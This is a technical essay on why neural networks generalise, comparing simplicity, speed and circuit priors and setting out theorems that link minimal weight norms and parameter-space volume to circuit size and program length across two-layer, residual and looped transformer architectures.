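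The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, doubted the link to program length in a comment on the post. He argued that Kolmogorov complexity normally enters Solomonoff's method because someone chooses a prior that gives each hypothesis $\rho$ the weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$. Bayesian learning also works with other weights, so describing a network's parameters as programs doesn't by itself bring in $K$. In a model with continuous parameters, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the logarithm of the amount of data, while the prior affects only a constant term. Any relation between $\lambda$ and $K$ would therefore need its own proof.

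Murfet did accept such a relation in another setting. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge showed in 2021 that if the code of a Turing machine can vary continuously, each bit the machine doesn't use leaves a direction in which the code can change without effect. The length of the code then sets an upper limit on the learning coefficient, and the shortest code for a function sets the tightest limit. This agrees with one half of Bushnaq's conjecture, that a short program guarantees a low $\lambda$. It leaves open whether a low $\lambda$ requires a short program, and Murfet notes that the coefficient contains more information than the length.

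Wei, Chen and Ma find a similar difference between architectures in their upper bounds on the number of training examples a suitable learner needs. For feedforward networks that approximate a logical circuit, the bound grows polynomially with the size of the circuit, however large the network is. For transformers that simulate a Turing machine, it grows polynomially with the size of the machine's alphabet and set of states, and with only the logarithm of its running time. These bounds don't show that feedforward networks need more examples for long computations, or that gradient descent is a suitable learner.

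Hänni argued for measuring cost by circuit size in a comment on the discussion with Bushnaq and Vaintrob. Neural networks already resemble circuits, whereas a function can have a small program but no small circuit, so Hänni expects any precise correspondence to be between networks and circuits. Hänni proposes imagining that a random circuit produced all the data, with smaller circuits more likely, and using Bayesian reasoning to predict new outputs from those already seen. One could then explain why a network generalises by showing that it does something close to this.

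The comparison is with boolean functions and fixed circuits, so it suits a multilayer perceptron better than a looped network. Even for perceptrons, Hänni expects it to hold only under some conditions. In one limit where the layers become infinitely wide, a network stops learning useful intermediate quantities and fits the data with a weighted sum of fixed patterns instead of finding a small circuit with several layers. Hänni described the calculations behind this example as loose, but expected many other combinations of architecture and prior to generalise poorly too.

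### What counts as a speed prior

People in this debate use "speed prior" to mean several things. Hubinger applies it to a class of priors that includes penalties on circuit size, on circuit depth, and on combinations of a Turing machine's running time and program length. One commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected that it is unusual to count circuit size as a measure of speed, and that intuitions about programs are a poor guide to large random networks. The commenter thought the most important prior is the probability of a function under the distribution of initial weights (the $P(f)$ of the first section).

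The objection to the name seems right, since circuit size counts all the gates, including those that operate in parallel, and Hubinger agrees that it is partly a measure of description length. This is also why circuit size can serve as a prior on its own. There are only finitely many circuits of a given size, but infinitely many programs can take the same number of steps, so a prior based on running time also needs a penalty on program length.

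Penalties on size and depth can also favour opposite solutions. A lookup table for a million inputs needs only about 20 layers of simple selections, since each layer can halve the number of remaining entries, but it needs about a million gates. Hubinger warns that a strong enough penalty on depth or running time would produce such a table. A second commenter replied that some functions are even shallower, such as one that returns the last digit of its input, and Hubinger answered that realistic tasks are rarely that easy. A penalty on size would still discourage the table. In an unshared network each gate uses parameters whatever its depth, so Pope's main argument concerns size. Depth matters only to the secondary argument about short parallel circuits.

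### A network has only one size

Nora Belrose rejected Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and circuit priors as irrelevant to neural networks. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose told Hubinger that training searches through the parameters of one arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, and not through programs or circuits of different lengths.

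Belrose is right about running time in the literal sense, since a given feedforward network takes the same time to run whichever function it computes. Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size. Belrose didn't see how, and asked for an example.

For programs, the fixed-length version of Solomonoff's prior is such an example, since shorter programs can be padded with unused bits. A similar prior for circuits can be defined by drawing a list of $S$ gates, each of which performs a random operation on two random sources from among the inputs and the earlier gates. The last gate gives the answer. If a function of 10 inputs needs 20 gates, the first 19 gates and the last one can compute it. The gates in between can do anything, because the last gate doesn't use their outputs. This arrangement alone has a probability of about $2^{-259}$ with $S = 1{,}000$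 and about $2^{-279}$ with a million gates. Making the circuit a thousand times larger therefore takes only 20 more bits, all of them to specify the last gate's sources.

The reply depends on the network being larger than necessary to fit the training data. Hubinger cites double descent, in which performance on new data can get worse as networks approach the size at which they can only just fit the training data, then improve as they grow further. Hubinger treats this as evidence against speed priors, because choosing the smallest network that fits would give the worst results. But choosing a small network differs from preferring a small circuit inside a large one. A network that can only just fit the data has few unused parts, so it has few ways to give simple functions more volume than complex ones.

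With the random list of gates, a small circuit guarantees a function at least a certain share of the possibilities, but a function without a small circuit could still have a share as large. At most $2^b$ functions can each have a share above $2^{-b}$, so if a fixed program lists them, about $b$ bits are enough to identify any of them by its position. A function with a large share must therefore have a short description, but that description could be a program that runs for a very long time. Hänni lists as an open problem finding a precise setup in which choosing uniformly among circuits up to a certain size favours the small ones in the way a simplicity prior would, and suspects that the claim could be false for a carelessly chosen setup.

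## Theorems on the smallest weights that compute a function

Weight decay reduces a network's weight norm during training, so it may favour functions that the network can compute with a small norm. These functions are easier to identify than the share of parameter space each function occupies, because only the smallest-norm weights for each function matter. For two kinds of network without weight sharing, researchers have related the smallest norm to the size of a loop-free formula or circuit. For a looped transformer, the smallest norm depends on the length of the shortest program, regardless of how long that program runs.

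### Two layers and a list of cases

The simplest result is exact. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, study networks with one hidden layer, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit detects one combination of inputs. For example, a unit can detect the case where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and $x_3$ is 0 by computing

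$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1),$$

which is 1 in that case and 0 in all others. The output unit answers "yes" if any hidden unit is active, and one extra sign can swap "yes" and "no" for the whole network.

Such a network is a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of several ANDs. Each hidden unit is one AND, and each nonzero first-layer weight is one input in that AND. Apart from the order of the hidden units, networks and formulas correspond one to one. The smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights that can compute a function therefore equals the length of its shortest DNF. Since each of these weights is 1 or −1, their number equals their sum of squares, which weight decay penalizes. The output layer adds one weight per hidden unit.

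This length can be very large for functions that are easy to compute step by step. Parity, for example, is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Changing any one input changes the output, so every AND must include all $k$ inputs, and the formula needs a separate AND for each of the $2^{k-1}$ combinations with an odd number of 1s. Its length is $k\,2^{k-1}$, which is 32 for four inputs and 10,485,760 for twenty.

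The lack of weight sharing is only part of the reason, because a deeper network without sharing could compute parity by combining two inputs into one bit, combining that bit with the next input, and so on. Each combination takes four gates (AND, OR or NOT), so parity of twenty inputs takes 76 gates. The two-layer result is a clean example of a smallest norm that equals a measure of complexity, but it greatly overstates the weights a deep network needs for repeated computation.

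Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, tested whether a penalty on the norm helps a learner find short formulas. The learner trained a seven-input network by accepting or rejecting random changes to its weights, rather than by gradient descent. With the penalty, it found the shortest formula for parity of four inputs, which has eight ANDs. The penalty didn't help with parities of more than four inputs, whose shortest formulas are much longer.

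### Residual networks and circuit size

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates the weights of deep residual networks (ResNets) to circuit size. These networks take real numbers as inputs, but a circuit works on binary digits, so it can only approximate a real-valued function. Let $C(f,\varepsilon)$ be the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates $f$ to within an error $\varepsilon$. If $C(f,\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-3}$, reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many gates.

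Jacot doesn't measure the weights by their sum of squares. The simplest version of the measure is

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i a_i, \qquad a_i = |\theta_i| \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} \right\rVert ,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes. A weight adds more to the total if it is large or if the output is sensitive to it.

A pruning argument connects this measure to circuits. Multiply each weight by $P_i/\lambda_i$, where $P_i$ is a random whole number with mean $\lambda_i$. This leaves the weight unchanged on average, but if $\lambda_i$ is small, $P_i$ is usually zero and the weight disappears. When $P_i$ follows a Poisson distribution, the expected squared error in the output is about $\sum_i a_i^2/\lambda_i$, and on average at most $\sum_i \lambda_i$ weights survive. Choosing $\lambda_i = a_i R_{\text{lin}}/\varepsilon^2$ gives an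 error of $\varepsilon$ and leaves at most

$$\frac{R_{\text{lin}}(\theta)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

weights. If $R_{\text{lin}}$ is 10 and we tolerate an error of 0.1, then 10,000 weights are enough, even if the network started with a billion. A circuit can imitate the pruned network with about as many gates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

This calculation is approximate because it assumes each deletion has a small, separate effect. The proof uses a more complicated measure, $R(\theta)$, which also limits how much later layers can amplify an error. In the other direction, Jacot turns a circuit into a ResNet by replacing AND with a minimum, OR with a maximum and NOT with a change of sign. For an input between the values the circuit can represent, the network runs the circuit on several nearby values and blends the answers.

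Together, the two directions give upper and lower bounds. For any $\omega > 1$ and any small $\delta > 0$, and leaving out constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs,

$$C \lesssim \varepsilon^{-(\omega-\delta)} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; R \lesssim \varepsilon^{-(\omega-1)} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; C \lesssim \varepsilon^{-(2\omega+\delta)},$$

where $C$ is the size of the circuits and $R$ the measure of the ResNets that approximate $f$ to within $\varepsilon$. The $\delta$ absorbs logarithmic factors. With $\omega = 3$ and an error of 0.1, a circuit of 1,000 gates gives a ResNet with $R$ of about 100, but all we can infer from that $R$ is a circuit of at most about a million gates. Minimising $R$ therefore guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible.

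Jacot suspects that the gap is this wide only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. For a chain of smooth functions, each with ten inputs and two derivatives, the best possible exponent for circuit size is 5, and minimising $R$ guarantees an exponent of 6.5 rather than 10.

The step from circuits to ResNets has two further conditions. One is that the function must be Hölder continuous, which means that nearby inputs must have nearby outputs:

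$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le c\,|x-y|^{1/(\omega-\delta)}.$$

A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold can be computed by very small circuits but fails this condition. So $R$ reflects how smooth a function is as well as how much computation it takes.

The other condition concerns how the gates are arranged. For this step, the size of a circuit with $n_\ell$ gates in layer $\ell$ is $\bigl(\sum_\ell n_\ell^{2/3}\bigr)^{3/2}$. A thousand gates count as 1,000 if they are all in one layer, but as about 31,600 if each is in its own layer. The formula appears only in an upper bound on $R$, so it doesn't show that serial circuits need larger weights, which would support Pope's claim that networks prefer short parallel circuits to long serial ones. Jacot thinks the formula is probably an artefact of the proof or of the definition of $R$.

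$R$ can also be huge when the sum of squares is small, which is a more serious limitation for the argument about training. For example, forty residual layers can each double a positive number by adding a copy of it. Each layer needs two weights of 1, so the sum of squares is about 80. The network multiplies its input by $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. $R$ is always at least as large as the largest output, so it is at least a trillion for inputs up to 1, yet weight decay would penalize this network only lightly. Jacot's theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary weight decay favours small circuits.

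The pruning argument shows that a long computation without a shortcut needs large weights in Jacot's sense, because $R$ must be at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. If the smallest circuit that approximates a function to within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ has a trillion gates, $R$ must be at least about 100,000, even if a short program computes the function. Jacot therefore expects a learner that looks for small circuits to do worse than one that looks for short programs when the solution's running time is much larger than its description length.

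### A program in the pattern of the weights

Musat's theorem concerns a transformer that runs a single block in a loop. After each pass, the transformer adds one position to its working text, and it stops when an internal signal turns positive, so neither its running time nor its memory has a limit. The weights have constant precision: they are whole multiples of a fixed step $\delta$, up to a fixed maximum. For a function $f$ that turns strings of symbols into other strings, and always finishes,

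$$\min_{F_\theta = f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}.$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the function the transformer computes, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power $p$. With $p=2$, this is the sum of the squared weights. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ grows.

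Dividing the norm by $\delta^p$ gives roughly a count of the nonzero weights, in which a weight of size $\delta$ adds exactly 1 and larger weights add more. Weight decay can't shrink a nonzero weight below $\delta$ without removing it.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has $N$ nonzero weights. Units that receive no nonzero weight do nothing, so we can remove them, which leaves at most about $N$ units. To describe the network, we state how many nonzero weights each row of each weight matrix contains, then give the column and value of each weight. The columns take $\log_2 N$ bits per weight, and the rest takes a constant number of bits per weight when the weights are as small as the precision allows. A fixed simulator can run any network from such a list. The list and the simulator together form a program for $f$, which can't be shorter than the shortest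 one:

$$K(f) \le N\log_2 N + O(N).$$

So $N$ must be at least about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$. This lower bound depends on the weights having limited precision, because one weight with unlimited digits could hold an entire program.

The other half turns a program into a network. In a large table that is mostly zeros, a nonzero weight carries information through its position. Placing it in one of a million cells selects one of a million possibilities, which is about 20 bits, even if its value is always $\delta$. Musat encodes the program as a pattern of $k$ nonzero entries in a table $W$ with $b$ rows and $b$ columns. There are $\binom{b^2}{k}$ such patterns, so the table can hold

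$$\log_2 \binom{b^2}{k}$$

bits.

The network must also be able to read its own table. It keeps two counters, $r$ for the row and $c$ for the column, each a list of $b$ numbers with a single 1 at the current place. On each pass it computes

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{b} \max\bigl(0,\; (Wc)_i + \delta r_i - \delta\bigr).$$

The product $Wc$ selects the current column. Subtracting $\delta$ brings every entry of that column to zero or below, but adding $\delta r_i$ cancels the subtraction in the current row, so the result $z$ is the entry at the current row and column. The network copies $z$ into the working text and moves to the next cell. The counters and the reader add about $11b$ weights, and their share of the total approaches zero as the program grows.

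Once the whole pattern is in the text, a fixed interpreter in the same block decodes it and runs the program. The interpreter simulates a Turing machine, and each position in the text is one cell of the tape. Attention heads fetch the contents of neighbouring cells, and a dense layer looks up the next move. The text grows by one position per pass, so the machine never runs out of tape. Since the interpreter is the same for every program, it adds only a constant number of weights.

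### A million-bit program

If the shortest program for a function has 1,000,000 bits, the formula gives

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{\log_2 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 50{,}000$$

nonzero weights. This figure doesn't depend on the running time, because a longer run only takes more passes through the same weights. The construction itself spends passes freely. With the table dimensions in the proof, which are 2,518 by 2,518 for a program of this length, the network takes 6.3 million passes just to load the program before it starts on the task.

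But the theorem is asymptotic, and a million-bit program is far from the limit. The table in the proof would need about 375,000 nonzero entries for this program. A table of about 4,000 by 4,000 would reduce the total for the table and its reader to roughly 160,000 weights, still three times the formula's figure. Convergence is very slow. Even for a program of $2^{100}$ bits, the table in the proof needs 36 per cent more entries than the formula gives. For very short programs, such as the 810-bit loop in the previous section, the interpreter could easily need more weights than everything else, and the theorem gives no useful number.

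Real looped transformers also differ from the one in the theorem, which uses exact arithmetic and attention that always selects the highest-scoring position. Real ones run for a limited number of passes on a text of limited length. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped architectures with constant-precision weights if they can simulate any Turing machine. A network that loops its block eight times can't, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even though it can reuse a step eight times without extra weights.

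The link to weight decay also requires a condition on the strength of the penalty. Musat proves that the solution that minimizes the sum of error and norm penalty compresses the data almost as well as possible if the penalty per nonzero weight is about $\log_2 B$ bits, where $B$ is the length of the best combined description of the function and the data. If $B$ is a million bits, the penalty is about 20 bits per weight. Nobody knows $B$ in advance, but overestimating it a thousandfold only raises the penalty to about 30 bits. The result covers only the global minimum, which gradient descent may not get near.

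### Where the theorems diverge

Parity shows how the smallest weights depend on the architecture:

| Number of inputs | Two-layer network: nonzero first-layer weights | Deep circuit: gates | Looped network: weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 12 | a fixed number |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | 76 | the same number |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10³⁰³ | 3,996 | the same number |

If the gates form a tree, Jacot's construction turns the circuit into a ResNet whose $R$ grows at most linearly with the number of inputs. So for parity, depth matters far more than weight sharing. Going from two layers to many replaces exponential growth with linear growth, and adding a loop then removes only the linear growth that remains.

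The contrast between Jacot's theorem and Musat's is much sharper for functions with a short program but no small circuit. In the previous section, a short program searched through all functions of 20 inputs for one that no small circuit computes. We can change the program to take the number of inputs, $n$, as a setting and search for a function that no small circuit approximates. Most functions of $n$ inputs qualify, even if "small" allows a number of gates that grows almost as fast as $2^n$. By Jacot's theorem, a ResNet that computes the chosen function needs an $R$ that grows exponentially with $n$. A looped transformer would take an extremely long time to run, but it needs only the weights for the interpreter and the search program, which gets longer only by the digits of $n$.

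Musat also derives a bound on errors that has no term for running time. If a looped transformer with $N$ nonzero weights, all of size $\delta$, fits $n$ randomly chosen examples perfectly, its error rate on new examples is very likely below

$$\frac{N\log_2 N + O(N)}{n}.$$

For a million-bit program, the bound becomes informative only after about a million examples, whether the program runs fast or slowly.

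These theorems measure different things, so we can't subtract one result from another to find how much the smallest weights grow when a loop is removed. Musat's norm is essentially a count of weights, while Jacot's $R$ depends on how sensitive the output is to each weight. Musat's functions also accept inputs of any length, whereas a ResNet or a two-layer network has a fixed number of inputs. The theorems do show that running time by itself never raises the smallest norm in Musat's looped transformer, and that $R$ must be large in a ResNet whenever every circuit for the function is large.

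### Why random weights are different

Pope's argument depends on the share of weight settings that compute a function, and a function with a small minimum norm need not have a large share. Musat's negative result on random weights covers looped transformers that grow without limit. Their weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, which may change as the network grows. The outcome depends on $\mu$, the expected number of nonzero weights.

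If the expected number of nonzero weights, $\mu$, grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. The number of nonzero weights stays close to its average, and it falls below half the average with probability at most $4/\mu$. When $\mu$ is a million, that probability is at most four in a million.

If $\mu$ stays finite, almost every network is dead. To produce any output, the network needs at least one internal number that some nonzero weight writes to and that another nonzero weight connects to the output. When a limited number of nonzero weights are scattered over an ever larger network, two of them almost never meet in this way. Among $d$ weights in total, the probability that the network ever produces an output or stops is at most

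$$\frac{2\mu^2}{d}.$$

With 1,000 nonzero weights expected among a billion, this is 0.2 per cent.

Draws of weights with unlimited $\mu$ might still favour short programs, because a network with a large norm can compute a simple function if most of its weights don't affect the output. Musat leaves this question open. But the theorem on norms doesn't directly give a prior over functions in this case. Assigning each function a probability proportional to $\beta^{-N}$, where $N$ is its smallest norm in units of $\delta^p$ and $\beta$ is some constant, doesn't solve the problem. There are roughly $2^K$ functions of complexity about $K$, while $N$ grows only as $K/\log_2 K$, so the number of functions grows faster than their probabilities shrink, and the total is infinite for every $\beta$.

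The two-layer networks show the same separation without loops or infinite width. Consider the function of seven inputs that returns the first input. Its shortest formula mentions one input, so a single nonzero first-layer weight is enough. But a network that can express every function of seven inputs needs 64 hidden units, and if we draw its first-layer weights at random from −1, 0 and 1, nearly all of these units will detect some pattern in the inputs. The network then returns the first input only if every one of those units detects only patterns in which that input is 1 (or 0, if the network swaps "yes" and "no"). Each unit does so with probability about 1/3, so the function's share of the weight settings is at most about $3^{-64}$, or $2^{-101}$. With eight inputs and 128 hidden units, the limit falls to about $2^{-203}$, although one nonzero weight is still enough. Mingard proves that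 the share shrinks at this rate for parity functions in general, of which this is the simplest. Spare units in these networks make such functions less likely under random weights, because each unit has to avoid giving a wrong "yes".

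## How much of parameter space a simple function occupies

Pope's argument assumes that when a network leaves out a computation, the parameters for that computation are free to vary. They weren't in the two-layer networks of the previous section, because a wrong "yes" from any spare unit had to be prevented. Whether the assumption holds elsewhere depends on how much the idle parts of a network can interfere with the working parts.

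### Idle bits and idle neurons

The assumption holds exactly for programs, since the "garbage bits" that pad out a short program can take any value. In the discussion with Hänni and Vaintrob, Bushnaq applied the same argument to weights, suggesting that simple fits to the data correspond to exponentially more parameter settings than complicated ones.

But a network reads all of its weights. Suppose each layer of a dense network has 1,000 neurons, and a solution needs only 10 in each layer. Of the million weights between two layers, the 100 that link working neurons must take particular values. Another 9,900 lead from idle neurons into working ones and must be close to zero so that the idle neurons don't interfere. The remaining 990,000 lead into idle neurons and can take any value.

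At 8 bits per constrained weight, the solution takes 80,000 bits per layer, a hundred times as many as in a network with only 10 neurons per layer. A solution with 20 working neurons per layer takes 160,000. Idle neurons increase the number of bits every solution takes, but the solution with fewer working neurons still occupies far more of parameter space.

Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of redundancy in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). They consider a large network whose weights are redrawn at random until it fits all the training data. If a much narrower network could have produced the labels, the large network will typically generalise. The number of examples it needs depends roughly on how many parameters matter for imitating the narrow network, not on the large network's total.

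A general bound shows why. Let $U$ be the set of functions that fit $m$ training examples, and $P(U)$ the probability that random weights compute one of them. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, state that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected error $\epsilon$ on new examples satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

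If specifying the correct function takes 80,000 bits, $P(U)$ is at least $2^{-80{,}000}$, and about 530,000 examples guarantee an error below 10 per cent. If the function constrained all million weights, the same guarantee would take about 53 million examples. The bound relies on premise 1, that training picks among the networks that fit the data as random draws would.

### Two weights that multiply

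The learning coefficient $\lambda$, introduced earlier as the rate at which the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks, can be worked out by hand for a very small network. Take $f(x) = abx$, a chain of two weights, and suppose the correct output is always zero. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the mean squared error is $a^2b^2$. With $a$ and $b$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the share of settings with an error below $\varepsilon$ is

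$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Bigl(1 + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\Bigr).$$

The exponent of $\varepsilon$ gives $\lambda = 1/2$, although the network has two weights, because $b$ can take any value when $a$ is near zero, and vice versa. The logarithm appears because there are two such ways to switch the chain off. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) gives the general law that the volume behaves like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$, where $m$ is the multiplicity, which is 2 here.

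| Network and target | $\lambda$ | Share with error below 0.0001 | Share with error below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $abx$, target 0 | 1/2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |
| $ax$, target 0 | 1/2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| $abx$, target $0.5x$ | 1/2 | 0.69% | 0.069% |
| $a + bx$, target 0 (inputs averaging zero) | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |

The chain is about eight times as likely to compute nothing as to compute $0.5x$ at the looser tolerance, and about eleven times as likely at the stricter one. It is also more likely to compute nothing than the single weight is. One weight near zero is enough to switch off a chain of any length. Premise 2 therefore works well for an unused chain, because each step doesn't need its own near-zero weight. In the last row, the two weights do separate jobs and both must be near zero, so the exponents add up, as expected from premise 3.

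Halving the tolerated error multiplies the volume by about $2^{-\lambda}$, so it takes about $\lambda$ more bits to specify a parameter setting within that volume. In a comment on *Proof idea*, Murfet used this to bound the description length of a good parameter setting, with about $\lambda\log_2(\varepsilon/\eta)$ bits needed to go from tolerance $\varepsilon$ to a stricter tolerance $\eta$.

These results concern very small tolerances, which a network of practical size may never get near. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes a theory of wide networks in which the volume doesn't depend on the neighbourhood of a special point like $a=b=0$. To a first approximation, each neuron draws its incoming weights at random from one fixed distribution, and the outputs are correct because the neurons' errors average out. The number of bits then grows with the number of neurons, so if this description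 fits, widening the network would add bits without adding computation steps.

### A bound on prediction errors

In September 2025 Bushnaq derived an error bound from the same volumes. In *From SLT to AIT*, a learner starts with a uniform prior over all weights in a box and updates it by Bayes' rule after each example. Let $E_N$ be its total expected error on the first $N$ examples, in bits, where giving the right answer a probability of one half counts as one bit. Let $E_N(w^*)$ be the total for a single network with fixed weights $w^*$. Then for any $w^*$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$,

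$$E_N \le E_N(w^*) + C(w^*,\varepsilon) + N\varepsilon, \qquad C(w^*,\varepsilon) = -\log_2\frac{\text{volume of } W_\varepsilon}{\text{volume of the box}}.$$

$W_\varepsilon$ contains the weight settings whose log-probabilities stay within $\varepsilon$ bits of those of $w^*$ on every possible input. The proof uses the fact that the learner averages over all weights, so counting only those in $W_\varepsilon$ underestimates how well it predicts. Those weights make up a share $2^{-C}$ of the box, and each does at most $\varepsilon$ bits worse than $w^*$ per example.

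Suppose, for example, that $C$ grows as $50\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, as it would if 50 parameters were constrained separately, each to a range proportional to $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 examples, the best tolerance is about 0.007, and the learner makes at most about 430 bits more error than $w^*$. With a million examples, the bound rises to only about 760 bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit per example.

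Unlike the usual theorems about $\lambda$, Bushnaq's bound doesn't assume that all examples come independently from one distribution, so it still holds if a classifier learns from outdoor photographs and then labels indoor ones. But $W_\varepsilon$ requires agreement on all inputs, not just on average over the training data, so according to the post's later text, $C$ is presumably at least as large as the corresponding quantity for the training distribution. Nobody has measured how much larger it is.

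The bound applies equally to looped and unshared networks because it does not depend on steps, loops or running time. It guarantees good predictions if some accurate network occupies a large volume of parameter space. To derive a preference for short programs from this bound, one must also show that short programs occupy large volumes.

### Why shorter programs don't gain the full volume

Bushnaq proposes that, for suitable architectures, $C$ should be at most the length of the program plus a fixed amount for simulating a computer inside the network. Recurrent networks and transformers that write a chain of thought are the natural candidates, since they can run a stored program. Bushnaq tried to prove the bound for these transformers but didn't succeed.

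The difficulty is in storing the program. In a comment on the post, Bushnaq considers storing each bit in one ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. A short program leaves some of these neurons unused. Giving an unused neuron a very negative constant keeps it from firing, and its other weights can then take almost any value, as long as they don't grow large enough to outweigh the constant. But the padding argument works only if the constant and the weights are all completely unconstrained.

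Suppose a storage neuron in use takes 80 bits, and an idle one takes 4 to keep its constant low enough. Removing one neuron from the program then saves 76 bits instead of 80, which hardly affects a comparison between two programs. But a million idle neurons would take 4 million bits even if the network's program were tiny, and a bound based on program length must account for those bits.

In an earlier exchange with Murfet, Bushnaq gave a bound in which each bit of program takes about $\tfrac92 + \tfrac52 d$ parameters, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. For a width of 1,000 and 8-bit parameters, that is about 20,000 bits of volume per bit of program. Bushnaq called the construction "stupidly inefficient" and hoped to bring the factor down to one. But the factor multiplies the length of the program, not its running time, so repeating a step a thousand times in a looped network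 still takes no extra volume, as long as the network has enough time to run it.

### Program length is only an upper limit

The same exchange settled part of Murfet's objection that program length enters Solomonoff's method through a chosen prior, while $\lambda$ multiplies the logarithm of the amount of data. Bushnaq replied that nobody has to choose the prior, because a uniform prior over the weights already favours short programs if a few layers simulate a computer and the others store its program. Murfet accepted that this could work but pointed out that it gives only an upper bound on $\lambda$, something like the program's length. Bushnaq agreed, since a transformer may be able to make the same predictions in another way with a much lower $\lambda$.

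*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a theorem in the other direction by constructing a single machine that imitates Bayesian learning with a given model. The machine repeatedly halves the range of each parameter at random, and at each step it writes a new data point from the centre of the current region. The regions shrink fast enough that the probability of any data under this machine stays within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}$, or about 5.2, of the Bayesian average.

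Solomonoff's prior $M$ includes this machine among all the others, which limits how long a description the data can need. Let $D = -\ln M$ be that length for $n$ independent examples, and let $T$ be the total error of the best parameters on them, also in natural logarithms. Then

$$D \le T + c + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $c$ doesn't grow with $n$ and includes the description of the network's architecture. The limit is slightly lower when the multiplicity is above 1. The theorem requires, among other things, that the model never gives any outcome a probability near zero. If a model fits the data with a small $\lambda$, the data therefore have a short description. The result doesn't say that every function with a short program has a small $\lambda$ in a given network, and for an unshared network the examples in the earlier sections suggest that many don't.

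### Extra computation that widens the target

Murfet's essay *Simple versus Short* gives a stronger objection to a plain penalty on computation. It considers a machine that reads its program from a tape and sometimes misreads a symbol. The probability of misreading each symbol is a parameter, and a Bayesian learner must find values that reproduce the right output. The important factor is how fast the output gets worse as a symbol becomes less reliable.

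Suppose the machine reads a certain symbol once, and the answer is wrong whenever it misreads it, with probability $h$. If we measure error by the square of the change in the output probabilities, it is $h^2$, and the symbol adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. Now let the machine run the whole program three times and take a majority vote. The answer is wrong only if it misreads the symbol at least twice, which has probability

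$$3h^2 - 2h^3.$$

The error is now about $9h^4$, so the symbol adds only 1/4. In general, if any $k$ misreadings of a symbol leave the answer unchanged, that symbol adds at most $1/(2k+2)$.

With a tolerated error of one in a million, $h$ can be at most 0.001 in the single run, but about 0.018 with the vote. The range is 18 times as wide, which saves about 4.2 bits per symbol. If the instructions for voting take 800 bits and the savings add up across symbols, voting increases the total volume once the program has more than about 190 symbols. The learner then favors the voting version, even though its program is longer and it runs three times as long.

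The example relies on reuse, since all three runs read the same tape. An unshared network would need three copies of the computation, each with its own weights. If one copy takes 800 bits, then getting at least two of three right takes about 1,598 bits, so voting makes the solution occupy a smaller fraction of parameter space. But even without weight sharing, extra computation can increase that fraction if it lets the network's other parameters vary more. For example, an 800-bit step that corrects errors by rounding a noisy value to 0 or 1 might allow each of 1,000 earlier parameters to vary over twice the range. That would save 1,000 bits, for a net saving of 200.

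Murfet doesn't know whether the training of real networks has this preference. One possible sign of it is that researchers have observed in transformers "backup heads", which are parts of the attention mechanism that take over when another part fails.

### Random networks on small functions

Several groups have drawn random weights and checked which functions the resulting networks compute. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, by Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, proves an exact result for the simplest case, a single unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of $n$ binary inputs is above zero and 0 otherwise. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of input combinations for which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $2^n-1$.

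With two inputs, for instance, the number of input combinations for which the unit outputs "yes" depends only on the weights' signs and on which weight is larger in magnitude. The number is three out of four if both weights are positive, two if only the larger is positive, one if only the smaller is, and zero if neither is. Each of these cases has probability 1/4.

This strongly favours lopsided functions, because there are so few of them. With seven input bits, "always no" has a probability of 1/128. The seven functions that answer "yes" to exactly one input have a combined probability of 1/128. Far more functions answer "yes" to about half the inputs, and all those with the same number of "yes" answers have a combined probability of at most 1/128. In the limit of infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias.

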